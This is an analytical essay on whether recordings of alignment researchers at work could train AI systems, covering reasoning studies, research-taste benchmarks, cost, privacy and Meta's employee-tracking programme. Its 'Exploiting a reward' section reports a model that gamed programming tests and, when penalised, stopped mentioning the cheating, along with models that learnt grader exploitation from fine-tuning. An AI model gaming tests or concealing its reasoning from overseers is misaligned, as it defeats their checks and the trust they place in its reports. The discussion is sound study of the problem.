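Recording people's reasoning would be unnecessary if models already produced the same kind. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of human and model reasoning so far. It covers about 192,000 model traces and 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud about 30 everyday problems, which fifteen models also attempted.

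Ten of the problems were story problems, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were open-ended case analyses. One diagnosis problem was about a friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is attentive in person. GPT-4.1 marked each trace for 28 elements of reasoning, such as checking a step, working backwards from a goal, or assessing one's own abilities. Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for trace length.

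On the shared problems, 25 of the 28 elements were more common in the models' traces, while people showed more awareness of their circumstances and of themselves. For anyone collecting training data, the most useful difference is in how incorrect traces compare with correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 2, logical coherence averaged 1.81 in people's correct traces and 1.02 in their incorrect ones, while the gap for models was 0.18. People spent 25% of their reasoning on monitoring and control when they were wrong and 17% when they were right, and some who were wrong said they weren't good at this type of problem. Models checked individual steps 71% less in their incorrect traces than in their correct ones.

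A model's wrong reasoning tends to read as smoothly as its right reasoning, while a person's wrong reasoning often shows signs of trouble. Some of this difference may come from effort, since a paid participant who isn't trying will probably be both incoherent and wrong. But if the pattern holds among people who are trying, human records contain examples of people noticing that something has gone wrong, which models trained on each other's polished traces would seldom get.

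As the problems became more open-ended, people checked their reasoning about as much as before and spoke more about their goals and the limits of their knowledge, while models did less of all three. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with models having learnt to check themselves through training on answers that a program could verify.

Two features of the study weaken its conclusions about open-ended problems. These problems had no definitive answers, so GPT-4.1 graded responses against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Correct" therefore partly means that a response agreed with another model's answer. People also leave well-practised steps unspoken, as Ericsson and Simon found, so the transcripts omit some of their reasoning.

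Li and colleagues then wrote instructions for each type of problem, based on the order of elements in successful traces. The instructions raised the accuracy of the five strongest models by 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, but the five weakest lost 3.6 points across all types. The gain supports the objection to collecting human data, because if a capable model can reason better on an open-ended problem after reading a paragraph of instructions, it may not need thousands of examples of how people do it.

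Models don't imitate people's thinking well when they are simply asked to. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used 630 utterances from ten university students who thought aloud while working through chemistry problems with tutoring software. GPT-4.1 had to write what each student would say next.

GPT-4.1's utterances were fluent but seldom close to what the students said. They averaged 0.16 on a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is a perfect match, and only 0.19 when the model also received the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback. After a student had said just "Two atoms", it produced a complete plan for the problem. Each of its utterances also followed from the previous one much more closely than the students' did, and the extra context doubled this difference.

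GPT-4.1 also overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36% of the next steps right, but its average estimate was 69%, or 83% with the extra context. It was barely better than chance at telling which steps a student would get right. A smaller open model was overconfident and too coherent in the same way.

Borchers and colleagues suggest that models learn mostly from expert solutions with the hesitation removed, just as Medawar complained that papers leave it out. They prompted models without fine-tuning them, and expect that a faithful simulation will probably need training on real think-aloud data.

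Neither study sampled researchers. Li and colleagues chose problems that needed no expertise, and the chemistry students were novices or intermediates. Borchers and colleagues note that experts' transcripts are generally more coherent and goal-directed than novices', so an experienced researcher's transcript may resemble a model's more than these students' did and show fewer signs of trouble.

### Research that no program can check

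Supporters of training on human records have two main replies to the success of reinforcement learning. One is that much alignment research, particularly the kind Carlsmith calls conceptual, can't be checked automatically. Li and colleagues found that models check themselves less on open-ended problems, which supports this reply because it suggests that habits learnt on checkable problems don't fully carry over.

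The reply doesn't cover all research, since Lu and colleagues rewarded a model based on the measured results of machine-learning experiments. It also doesn't show that the examples have to come from people. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model with eight billion weights on about 20,000 thinking trajectories for open-ended tasks, where answers can't be marked right or wrong. The developers chose imitation, but another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, generated the trajectories.

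Human records could also supply the missing score. Gong and colleagues did this by rewarding a model for proposing decisions similar to those the researchers had made. A record used this way needs only enough context to pose the question and an accurate account of the researcher's decision, not reasoning that a model can copy.

### Exploiting a reward

The other reply is the Google engineer's safety argument that a model trained by reward may learn to cheat. OpenAI researchers reported an example in March 2025. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a reasoning model learnt to make the tests pass without solving the problem, for instance by ending the program before the tests had run. It often described the plan in its reasoning. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the model continued to cheat but stopped mentioning it.

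A model trained only to imitate has no score to exploit, so training doesn't reward it for finding tricks of this kind, but it can still copy them. In a 2025 experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and other models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as padding a poem with the words a grader was looking for. The models then exploited scoring methods in new situations. Some human researchers use similar tricks, such as running variations of an analysis until one passes the 5% significance threshold, and honest logs of their work would include them. Hu and Clune warned that imitation could also pass on falsehoods and persuasive rationalisations.

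A few thousand logs may not remove the tricks that a leading model has already learnt through reinforcement learning. A direct test would train one copy of a pretrained model on research logs and another copy on scored research tasks, then count how often each cheats on the same new projects. Nobody appears to have run this test.

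## Whether the records show research judgement

A model can learn research judgement from a log only if the log records some. Research judgement covers several skills, which recent papers usually call "taste": choosing a question, predicting a result, deciding when to drop an approach, noticing an anomaly and choosing a check. A model would need different information to learn each skill, and researchers use some of them hundreds of times a year and others hardly ever.

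### Five kinds of decision

| Decision | What a log would have to contain | In the bracket log |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The questions she turned down, and what she knew about each at the time | Nothing. The log starts after she has chosen brackets |
| Predicting a result | Her expectation, written down before the result, and then the result | Entries 1 and 2: she hoped for a correlation of 0.9 and got 0.41 |
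| Deciding when to stop | The results so far, the time spent, the alternatives, and the attempts she continued as well as those she dropped | Entry 4, after two days on neurons |
| Noticing an anomaly | Everything on the screen, including the ordinary numbers she passed over | Entries 5 and 7 |
| Choosing a check | The doubt, the check and its outcome | Entries 5, 6, 8 and 9 |

The hardest information to collect is about the options and results the researcher didn't pursue. If she writes only that she chose brackets, a model learns that brackets are a possible subject, but not why she preferred them to arithmetic, which she may have considered only briefly. In entry 7 she noticed that removing the head didn't hurt performance on the shortest strings, but the log omits the dozens of other numbers she saw that day. Without them, a model can't learn what made this result stand out, and might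 learn to find something odd in every table.

Nobody appears to have counted how often researchers make each kind of decision. The version histories in ResearchTrails give a rough idea, and they contain only two or three abandoned decisions per project. Each team also chose a research question, but usually before the first commit, so the dataset has almost nothing on how they chose it.

Researchers choose projects rarely, which also makes it hard to tell who chooses well. Suppose half of all projects in a field succeed, and a researcher starts three a year. After twenty years she has made 60 choices. Chance alone typically shifts the success rate over 60 projects by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points, so a researcher whose true rate is 60% is hard to tell from an average one. If she also predicted the outcomes of 300 experiments a year, three years of logs would contain 900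 predictions. Chance would typically shift her score on those by only 1.7 points, so a 10-point advantage would be obvious. Records from a whole career could therefore show that she predicts experiments well without showing whether she picks good questions.

### Agreement with what people did

Anyone who trains a model on these records also needs a way to grade the model's decisions. One option, used by Gong and colleagues, is to compare them with what people did, but a model may then lose points for having a better idea.

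*IdeaTaste* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing models with whole research communities. AI agents search the literature and write many proposals in four areas, including code generation and automated research. The benchmark measures how closely the proposals as a group match the work the community later published. It does not penalize an agent for departing from one paper if enough other researchers took the same direction as the agent.

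Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the directions a community was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it went on to pursue. Experts who didn't know the source of each proposal rated the agents' ideas furthest below the published work on expected success and closest to it on presentation. Proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst, which suggests that most of those ideas were weak rather than ahead of their time. However, the comparison favours people, because failed ideas seldom become papers.

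### How a decision turned out

Later success is a more direct standard, and it is practical when experiments are quick. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight unpublished machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data. The model being tested played a Researcher, which could only describe experiments and interpret their results. A separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code, so the Researcher's programming skill didn't count. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for up to 40 hours.

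They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same rules with the same Coder. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed. A model that reaches the score in 20 hours when the expert took 40 has a multiplier of 2.

GPT-4 had a multiplier of 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5 had 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on the seven tasks it did not refuse. Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration.

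The transcripts show where the experts were still better. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with different random numbers, whereas the bracket researcher, in entry 9, trained two more networks before making a claim. The model also bundled several training runs into each experiment, so it rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

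Logs would be a natural way to teach such habits, but there may be easier ways. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that couldn't sit idle during an experiment unless it had already produced a large amount of reasoning. This version often wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its multiplier was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no improvement.

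A separate test of prediction used 1,173 experiments from the main runs. Each model read the description of an experiment and the scores of earlier ones, then predicted the new score. The best models closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation.

All this applies to research where someone else has chosen the problem and a program scores the work. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts never worked without the score, so nobody knows how much their performance would have dropped. Jaffe and Sherburn say their benchmark does not test the ability to pick problems worth solving.

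*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes closer to that choice. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, working once as a single researcher and once as a team. For each experiment, the agent set a threshold for the result and gave the probability of passing it. It then ranked the five. Other agents attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three language models judged the results.

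A researcher's log includes the outcomes of the experiments she ran but not of those she rejected, so it can't show whether she rejected the right ones. Running the low-ranked experiments as well supplies the missing outcomes.

The three auditors judged whether each experiment was sound and valuable. Before any experiment ran, two language models searched the literature for close prior work, and an experiment counted as new if neither found any. Of the 415 experiments, 194 were sound, valuable and new. The agent's first choice was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent wrote down first worked about as well, since the agent's ranking did better by 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank the experiments in roughly the order they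 had written them.

Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always forecasting the average success rate would have scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, forecast about as well as the agent that had done the background research.

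Only about 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. The judges were all language models, so the study can't show whether researchers rank their own ideas any better.

### What experts prefer

Many research decisions have no quick outcome, so evaluators usually ask experts which option they prefer instead. For alignment, the closest test is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, Anthropic's alignment blog, August 2026), which measures whether models agree with experts' choices between pairs of AI safety proposals. According to Kanke, automated judges reproduced those choices little better than chance.

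The models may lack the experts' judgement, or the experts may disagree among themselves. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of research proposals. Each made 15 choices to train the system and 10 to test it. Two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. Fan and colleagues explain this by saying that researchers can agree on how novel or general a proposal is but disagree on how much novelty matters.

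It is unclear how much these differences matter. A model of general preferences, learnt from other models' hindsight judgements of papers, scored 0.680 on the test choices. A perfect score is 1, and the researchers' more confident choices count for more. Adapting the model to each person raised the score only to 0.693. In a separate run with a smaller model, the gain was larger, from 0.538 to 0.613. Seventy test choices are too few to settle the matter.

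If tastes do differ this much, a model trained on many researchers' pooled logs might learn to predict what a typical researcher would pursue, without giving extra weight to the few whose unusual choices succeed.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Another weakness of expert preference is that experts can be wrong about ideas nobody has tried. In an earlier study, more than a hundred researchers in language processing wrote and reviewed ideas without knowing whether each came from a person or a language model. They rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel. For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, and other experts reviewed the finished projects blind.

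Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. Li and Chen report in their case study of this work that the model's ideas went from 6.00 to 4.13 on effectiveness, while the experts' went from 4.83 to 4.78. The final difference isn't significant when each idea counts as one data point, so the model's larger drop is better established than the experts' final lead. The model's ideas came from a system built on models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

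The experts' ideas scored almost the same after execution as before, possibly because people who have run many experiments discard unworkable ideas before writing anything down. If so, logs would record very little of the skill that separated the two groups, because that skill is tacit.

### Learning judgement from finished papers

Papers are much easier to get than logs, so several groups have tried to extract judgement directly from papers. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did this for research plans. A language model read each paper and wrote a research goal, a reference solution and a rubric, a list of requirements a good plan should meet. Another model cut the rubric to ten items.

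One paper was about improving the documentation that language models read before using software tools. The goal was to find a way to refine the documentation automatically. The rubric also included requirements that weren't in the goal, such as trying a wide variety of uses for each tool and having a rule for when to stop revising. A rubric can therefore preserve some of the researchers' judgement about what to check and when to stop, without any record of how they arrived at it.

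Goel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of Qwen3-30B on each of three datasets: 6,872 goals from machine-learning conference papers, 6,573 goals from preprints in eight subjects, and a medical set. A copy without this training graded the plans. The reward was the share of rubric items a plan satisfied, with a penalty for exceeding 750 words.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, against 7.31 for the untrained model's. They also judged 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. But the trained model won only 36% of the time on feasibility and 44% on clarity about what to do, and its plans had become more complicated. Nobody carried out any of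 the plans, and the experience of Si and colleagues suggests that a plan's rating beforehand is a weak guide to how well it will work.

Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model to imitate the reference solutions, and the share of rubric items its plans satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. The model learned the style of the solutions, down to their opening word, but began to ignore explicit requirements. Reinforcement learning raised the share to as much as 29.7%. The reference solutions themselves satisfied only 24.1% of the items, because the model that wrote them had left out many details.

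He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *GIANTS*, where they trained a model to anticipate new ideas. For each of 17,839 papers, they had a language model identify two earlier papers that it had combined. The model in training received summaries of the two earlier papers and had to write the main insight of the later one. For AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, the inputs might be summaries of a paper on deep neural networks and one on learning by self-play, and the answer would be to combine them.

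A language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the real insight. Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, averaged 4.75, and Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. He-Yueya and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 10,335 examples, which helped only slightly, with or without reconstructed traces (reasoning that Gemini had written with the answer in view). Rewarding the model for similarity to the real insight worked much better, putting it 34% to 35% ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Its training papers were all about language processing, but it also improved on physics, economics and other subjects.

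In both projects, language models wrote all the text that the student models imitated, so neither shows that imitating researchers' own records would fail. Both do show that a model can learn something from researchers' final results. But in *GIANTS*, the system finds the two parent papers by reading the later paper. Someone looking for a new idea has to choose which two of several million papers to combine, and that may be the harder part.

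Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to teach models which work is worth doing. From 2.1 million preprints they made 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. A prediction counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders of presentation.

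The best model, built on Qwen3-30B, improved from 69.7% to 82.7%. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, later than any in its training pairs, and 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores. The gains persisted when both papers in a pair were linked to the same researcher, so the model wasn't simply recognising famous names or institutions.

This source of feedback is large and easy to collect, but it rewards a different skill from the one a researcher needs at the start of a project. An abstract usually reports how well the method worked, whereas a researcher has to choose a project before she knows whether it will work. Citations also exist only for published work, so the training data leave out questions that were pursued without success. Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model to propose follow-up ideas. Three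 language models rated its ideas above those of the untrained version about four times out of five, but Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the ideas in experiments.

*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to the intermediate steps. The researchers reconstruct the gap in earlier work, the intuition and the full proposal behind each of 14,500 recent papers, and train a separate agent to produce each of these three parts. They reward the agents partly for agreeing with the reconstruction. The trained system scored 14% higher than the best open research system they compared it with. However, the judge was Qwen3.6-27B, the same model they had trained, so it may have scored their system's output too highly.

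### Why conceptual judgement is hard to label

Better recording wouldn't make it easier to evaluate the alignment research that Carlsmith calls conceptual. People have to evaluate it by thinking about it, a method he calls "comparatively underpowered". Empirical alignment research looks to him like normal science, which people have a good track record of evaluating, though it is harder to judge than a task where success is a number that should go up.

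Suppose a researcher is studying whether an AI system that behaves well while people can correct it will keep behaving well when they can't. A perfect recording of her work, including every thought, might show that she spent a week on one objection and then set it aside. To use this as an example of good judgement, someone would still have to decide whether she was right to set it aside.

In the bracket log, the next experiment shows whether the researcher's judgement was right. She doubted her 52%, changed the method and got 68%, so the doubt was justified. The conceptual researcher has no such experiment. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help if it will be known only once someone has built the system. If agreeing with her counts as success, a model learns her opinion, whether or not it is right. Other experts may be divided, since, as Carlsmith points out, people disagree about which existing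 alignment research is good.

A recording could still help graders evaluate the process that produced a piece of work, which Carlsmith distinguishes from evaluating the work itself. People often trust a colleague's argument partly because they know she was trying to get it right, and a recording would show whether she looked for objections and took them seriously. Graders could reward that without knowing whether her conclusion is true. But a model might learn to produce the signs of careful inquiry without being careful, because the signs are easier to copy.

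With imitation learning, the team doesn't have to label each step, only decide whom to record. This is probably the best argument for process records in conceptual research, where a reward is hardest to define. But experts would still disagree about whom to record, depending on which research programme they support, and nobody could use the resulting models to show who had chosen well.

Carlsmith would automate empirical work first. He hopes automated researchers could do much of it safely, including testing the methods people use to evaluate AI output, and that this would make conceptual work easier to automate later. Since he also worries about a shortage of data, someone may eventually need the records even under his plan.

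### What AI systems manage without the records

AI systems already do a good deal of research. For example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known alignment failures to work on, with benchmarks to improve, and the agents reduced the failures. No developer has said that it trained its systems on a corpus of researchers' thinking, but the laboratories don't publish their training data, so records of their own staff at work may have contributed.

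Agents did worse on work that requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Kanke cites the study as evidence of this weakness in judgement. The study covers only two cases, and the authors were judging attempts at their own questions, so they may have been unusually hard to satisfy.

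People still choose the research questions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which handles well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but added that "people still set our research priorities". Liu, Tao and colleagues note that high-level planning is a very small share of what OpenAI's agents produce. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how four leading laboratories used agents and found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets. This is weaker evidence about the models' ability than it seems, since a company may leave such decisions to its staff even when a model could make them.

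For experimental research, these results weaken the case for collecting records. Models have become better at designing experiments and predicting their results, apparently without researchers' logs, and they can practise on outcomes that no log contains. They still make mistakes such as trusting a single run or failing to drop an idea. Logs include situations where researchers face these choices, but a developer could also correct the mistakes by rewarding models for results that hold up when someone repeats the experiment.

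A small number of logs might be more useful as a test than as training data. A team could show a model the bracket log up to entry 4 and see whether it doubts the 52%. The researcher's doubt would be one reference answer, and the later entries would show that the doubt was justified. A few hundred such cases from different projects would measure a skill that *TasteVal* measures only through its effect on the final score.

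The case for records is stronger for choosing questions and for conceptual work, where models have the least to practise on. But ordinary logs show little about how researchers choose questions, because each project supplies one example at most and the researcher has often made the choice before she starts the log. Recordings of meetings where a group compares possible projects would be better, because they would include the options the group rejected and some of the reasons.

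## The size, cost and privacy of a possible corpus

Few people could make such recordings, because alignment is still a small field. There were about 620 full-time-equivalent technical researchers at 68 organisations, according to a count from September 2025. That count covers all of AI safety, so it includes people who test models for dangerous abilities or work on their security. It also misses some people. A reader at one listed centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not 10 as counted, and pointed out that many people do safety research at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety groups.

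### From a billion words to thirty million

A person speaking steadily says about 150 words a minute, or 9,000 an hour. If 100 researchers each recorded 200 hours of work, about a ninth of a working year, they would produce at most 180 million words. The table gives the same calculation for the whole field and for a more likely number of participants.

| Who records 200 hours each | Total hours | Words |
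|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers, talking all the time | 20,000 | 180 million |
| All 620, talking all the time | 124,000 | 1.1 billion |
| One in ten (62), talking all the time | 12,400 | 112 million |
| The same 62, talking a third of the time, with a fifth of the recordings unusable | 12,400 | 30 million |

The figures of one in ten and a third of the time are guesses. The estimate that a fifth would be unusable comes from the Game of 24 study, and thirty million words is the amount MIRI wanted for its dungeon stories.

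This is tiny next to a pretraining corpus. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about four tokens to three words, the 30 million words come to 40 million tokens, or one part in 375,000. Even if the whole field talked without a pause, its speech would amount to only one part in 10,000. Alignment researchers' speech alone is too little to pretrain a model on, and adding it to a general corpus would probably make little difference.

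The speech corpus would be large compared with the sets that developers use for fine-tuning. In 2023, Meta researchers fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, and it learnt to answer requests as an assistant does. The speech corpus would have more than fifty times as many tokens. The researchers hypothesised that the model had learnt nearly everything it knew in pretraining, and that the examples only taught it a style of answering.

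The right comparison depends on what a model needs to learn from the logs. If a leading model has already learned that a result near 50% can mean a broken test, a few hundred examples may be enough to train it to act on that knowledge. But a small set can't supply an expert's judgement if that judgement consists of thousands of patterns that no paper contains, and the shortfall against pretraining data is then the main concern.

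Counting decisions is more informative than counting words. Suppose, as before, that a researcher runs 300 experiments a year and chooses questions for three new projects. In 200 hours she would run about 33 experiments and have about a one-in-three chance of choosing a question. The 62 volunteers would record about 2,000 experiments and 20 choices of question. Even if all 620 researchers took part, they would record only about 200 choices of question. The corpus could plausibly support fine-tuning on how people respond to results, but it is far too small to teach a model how they pick problems.

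### What the volunteers would pay

Neel Nanda estimates that narrating work adds 10 to 20% to the time it takes, or 20 to 40 extra hours for 200 hours of work. Nanda is unusually practised at explaining himself, so others may need more.

The researcher then usually has to check the transcripts before anyone else sees them, because nobody else knows which remarks are sensitive. At a third of full speaking rate, 200 hours of recording gives 600,000 words, which take 40 hours to read once at 250 words a minute. Each volunteer would give up 60 to 80 hours, and the whole group between 3,700 and 5,000. At $100 an hour, that time would cost roughly $370,000 to $500,000.

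Computing adds little to that cost. In the Game of 24 study, Claude coded about 170 hours of speech for $74, and at that rate 12,400 hours would cost about $5,000. Research transcripts would be harder to code, but even at ten times the cost, the researchers' time would still be the main expense.

Screen recordings are harder to review, because a password or a colleague's message may be visible for only a second. Software can do part of the review. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Such a filter can look for names and telephone numbers, but it would struggle to recognize an unpublished result, which looks like any other number.

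Heavy redaction can also leave nothing worth training on. *AgentLogs* (2026) mentions TraceLab, a collection of logs from developers' coding agents (programs that write and run code under a person's direction). Its makers remove the prompts, tool inputs and the agent's output before release. After the same redaction, the bracket log would show only that the researcher ran something ten times. Removing just the accuracy figures would make the log nearly as uninformative.

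### Who would volunteer

Nanda published his recording as a "warts and all" account of research, and left in 15 minutes of looking for the cause of spikes in the training loss. Most people would be less comfortable publishing a recording like this.

Relying on volunteers can heavily skew a collection, as a dataset from software developers shows. *SWE-chat* (2026) is a public dataset of developers' sessions with coding agents. It contains only people who had switched on a public logging tool made by the company Entire, and its creators warn that these are early adopters. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) filtered one release down to 716 sessions and found that about 31% came from a single repository, entireio/cli. The address indicates that this repository holds the logging tool's own code, so many of the sessions were probably recorded by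 people building the tool.

*AgentLogs* points to another skew, toward sessions that ended well. Developers enter SWE-chat only if they install the tool and commit its records along with their code, and those who give up on an idea often have nothing to commit.

An alignment researcher's employer would often decide whether they could take part. About 140 of the 620 researchers in the 2025 count work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or the UK's AI Security Institute, none of which could let staff hand over recordings without a review. Independent researchers and students with public projects could take part much more easily.

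By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, several times the number of established researchers, and fellowships could make recording part of their programmes. That would quickly produce a large corpus, mostly of beginners' work. Like Schunn and Anderson's undergraduates, beginners would probably make basic mistakes that professors avoid. Every organisation is short of experienced researchers, and their 60 to 80 hours on the corpus would come out of the time they now spend supervising beginners.

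### Secrets and colleagues

The Google engineer who proposed the corpus in 2023 worried that collecting the data in one place would make it easier for a hacker or insider to do a lot of damage. The risk depends on who can use the resulting model. A small group of trusted people could run it on a closed system with little risk. If the model were open to anyone who wanted research advice, a user might get it to reveal a company's unpublished work or a researcher's social security number.

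The engineer's strangest example was a user who runs dozens of simulated conversations with Eliezer Yudkowsky to find the best way of persuading him of something. Redaction can't prevent this, because the danger comes from how well the model imitates him, and good imitation is the purpose of the corpus.

Consent to training is also hard to take back. A volunteer who changes her mind can have a recording deleted, but a model already trained on it keeps whatever it learnt. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word. The engineer wanted contributors to control when and to whom they released their data, and suggested they might store it themselves.

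Some results are dangerous to share. For example, a method for understanding a model's internals might also help people make models more capable. A careful researcher would turn off the recorder when discussing such a method, so the corpus would have the least data on the most important work.

Everyone in a meeting has to agree before it is recorded. California, where many alignment researchers work, requires the consent of all parties to record a confidential conversation. If each of five people independently agrees with probability 0.8, all five agree in about 33% of meetings (0.8⁵). Deleting the lines of those who refuse would save some recordings, but it would often remove the objection that a colleague was answering.

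People may also work differently when they know someone could be watching. Charles Bond and Linda Titus pooled 241 studies in 1983 and found that the presence of other people made complex tasks slower and less accurate, though the effects were small. A recorder is not the same as an audience, but a researcher who expects strangers to read the transcript has a reason to keep a half-formed hunch to herself, and the corpus is meant largely to capture such hunches. The engineer expected some researchers to find constant recording unsettling, and warned against a culture in which anyone felt obliged to take part.

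### What happened at Meta

In April 2026 Meta began recording its employees' computer use to train AI. *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) describes software on the work computers of US staff that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in approved programs and websites. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the approved list covered hundreds of sites, including GitHub and Slack. Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative and said its models needed examples of ordinary computer use, such as choosing from dropdown menus.

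Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave staff a more ambitious reason in May, according to Turner's *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool*. He said that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things", and that Meta's employees were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire for such tasks.

Meta staff in the United States could not opt out of the programme. When one asked about it, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that there was no way to do so on a company laptop, and advised people worried about Gmail not to check personal email at work. Platformer, which obtained the exchanges, reports that European privacy law and worker protections prevented Meta from running the programme in Europe.

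Meta was about to lay off some 8,000 people, and many employees suspected that they were training their replacements. According to Mint's *What is mouse-tracking software that has fumed Meta employees in US*, flyers appeared on vending machines and bathroom walls asking who wanted to work at the "Employee Data Extraction Factory". Some people quietly put off installing the mouse-tracking software, and more than 1,800 eventually signed a petition to scrap it.

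In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to apply for exemption. Later that month it halted the programme because private conversations, performance information and transcriptions had become visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Meta said it had no sign that employees had accessed the data improperly. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned, but has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

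People would choose to join an alignment corpus, which is its most important difference from Meta's program. The leak is still a bad sign, because a nonprofit holding the same kind of data would have far fewer people to protect it. Meta's concessions also show that consent leaves gaps in the record, since staff protect their privacy by avoiding personal email, pausing the recorder or delaying its installation. A researcher who can pause the recorder may well do so when her work is going badly.

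Asking for finished work avoids some of these problems. Roytburg mentions a report that OpenAI had contractors upload real documents from previous jobs, after removing anything confidential. Each contractor then has to decide what counts as confidential, and the documents, like papers, leave out the reasoning behind them.

### Whose research would go faster

Proponents of a corpus hope it would speed up alignment more than the rest of AI research. A speedup that helps both equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose the alignment work needed to make a dangerous capability safe would take ten years at today's pace, and developers would reach that capability in eight. A model that makes all research 25% faster shortens the alignment work to 8 years and the time to reach the capability to 6.4, so the alignment work still finishes 1.6 years late instead of two. To finish in time, alignment's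 speedup factor has to be at least 10/8, or 1.25, times that of the research leading to the capability. Anything that research models don't speed up, such as passing a law, also has less time before the capability arrives.

There are two decent arguments that the corpus would help alignment research more than it would help companies build stronger models. First, part of it would cover alignment questions, such as which objections to a safety proposal are fatal, and companies that mainly want stronger models have less use for that. Second, those companies have less need of the rest because they can record their own employees. If Meta recorded 1,000 employees for two months at 160 hours a month each, it would have 320,000 hours, about 26 times what the 62 volunteers would produce. Business Standard reports that the programme started inside Meta's AI unit, so some of that material may already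 show AI researchers at work.

This second argument also undercuts the plan. If companies have far more research data than alignment groups could gather, the groups have a head start only in skills specific to alignment, not in general research skill. They may lose even that head start, because fine-tuning a leading closed model requires sending their data to the company that owns it. They could use an open model instead, but it would be a weaker starting point.

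Which side of the dispute is right depends on how much of a log's value is specific to alignment. For experimental work, probably little of it is, because the patterns GPT-6 Astra extracted from machine-learning projects would be equally useful to an alignment researcher and a chip designer.

A group could measure the difference in a small pilot by fine-tuning one copy of a model on alignment logs and another on logs of ordinary machine-learning research, then testing both copies on both kinds of work. If the copies performed about equally well on each, recording experimental work would give alignment no special advantage, and the group could concentrate on recording conceptual discussions, which have fewer commercial uses.

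### Directing agents

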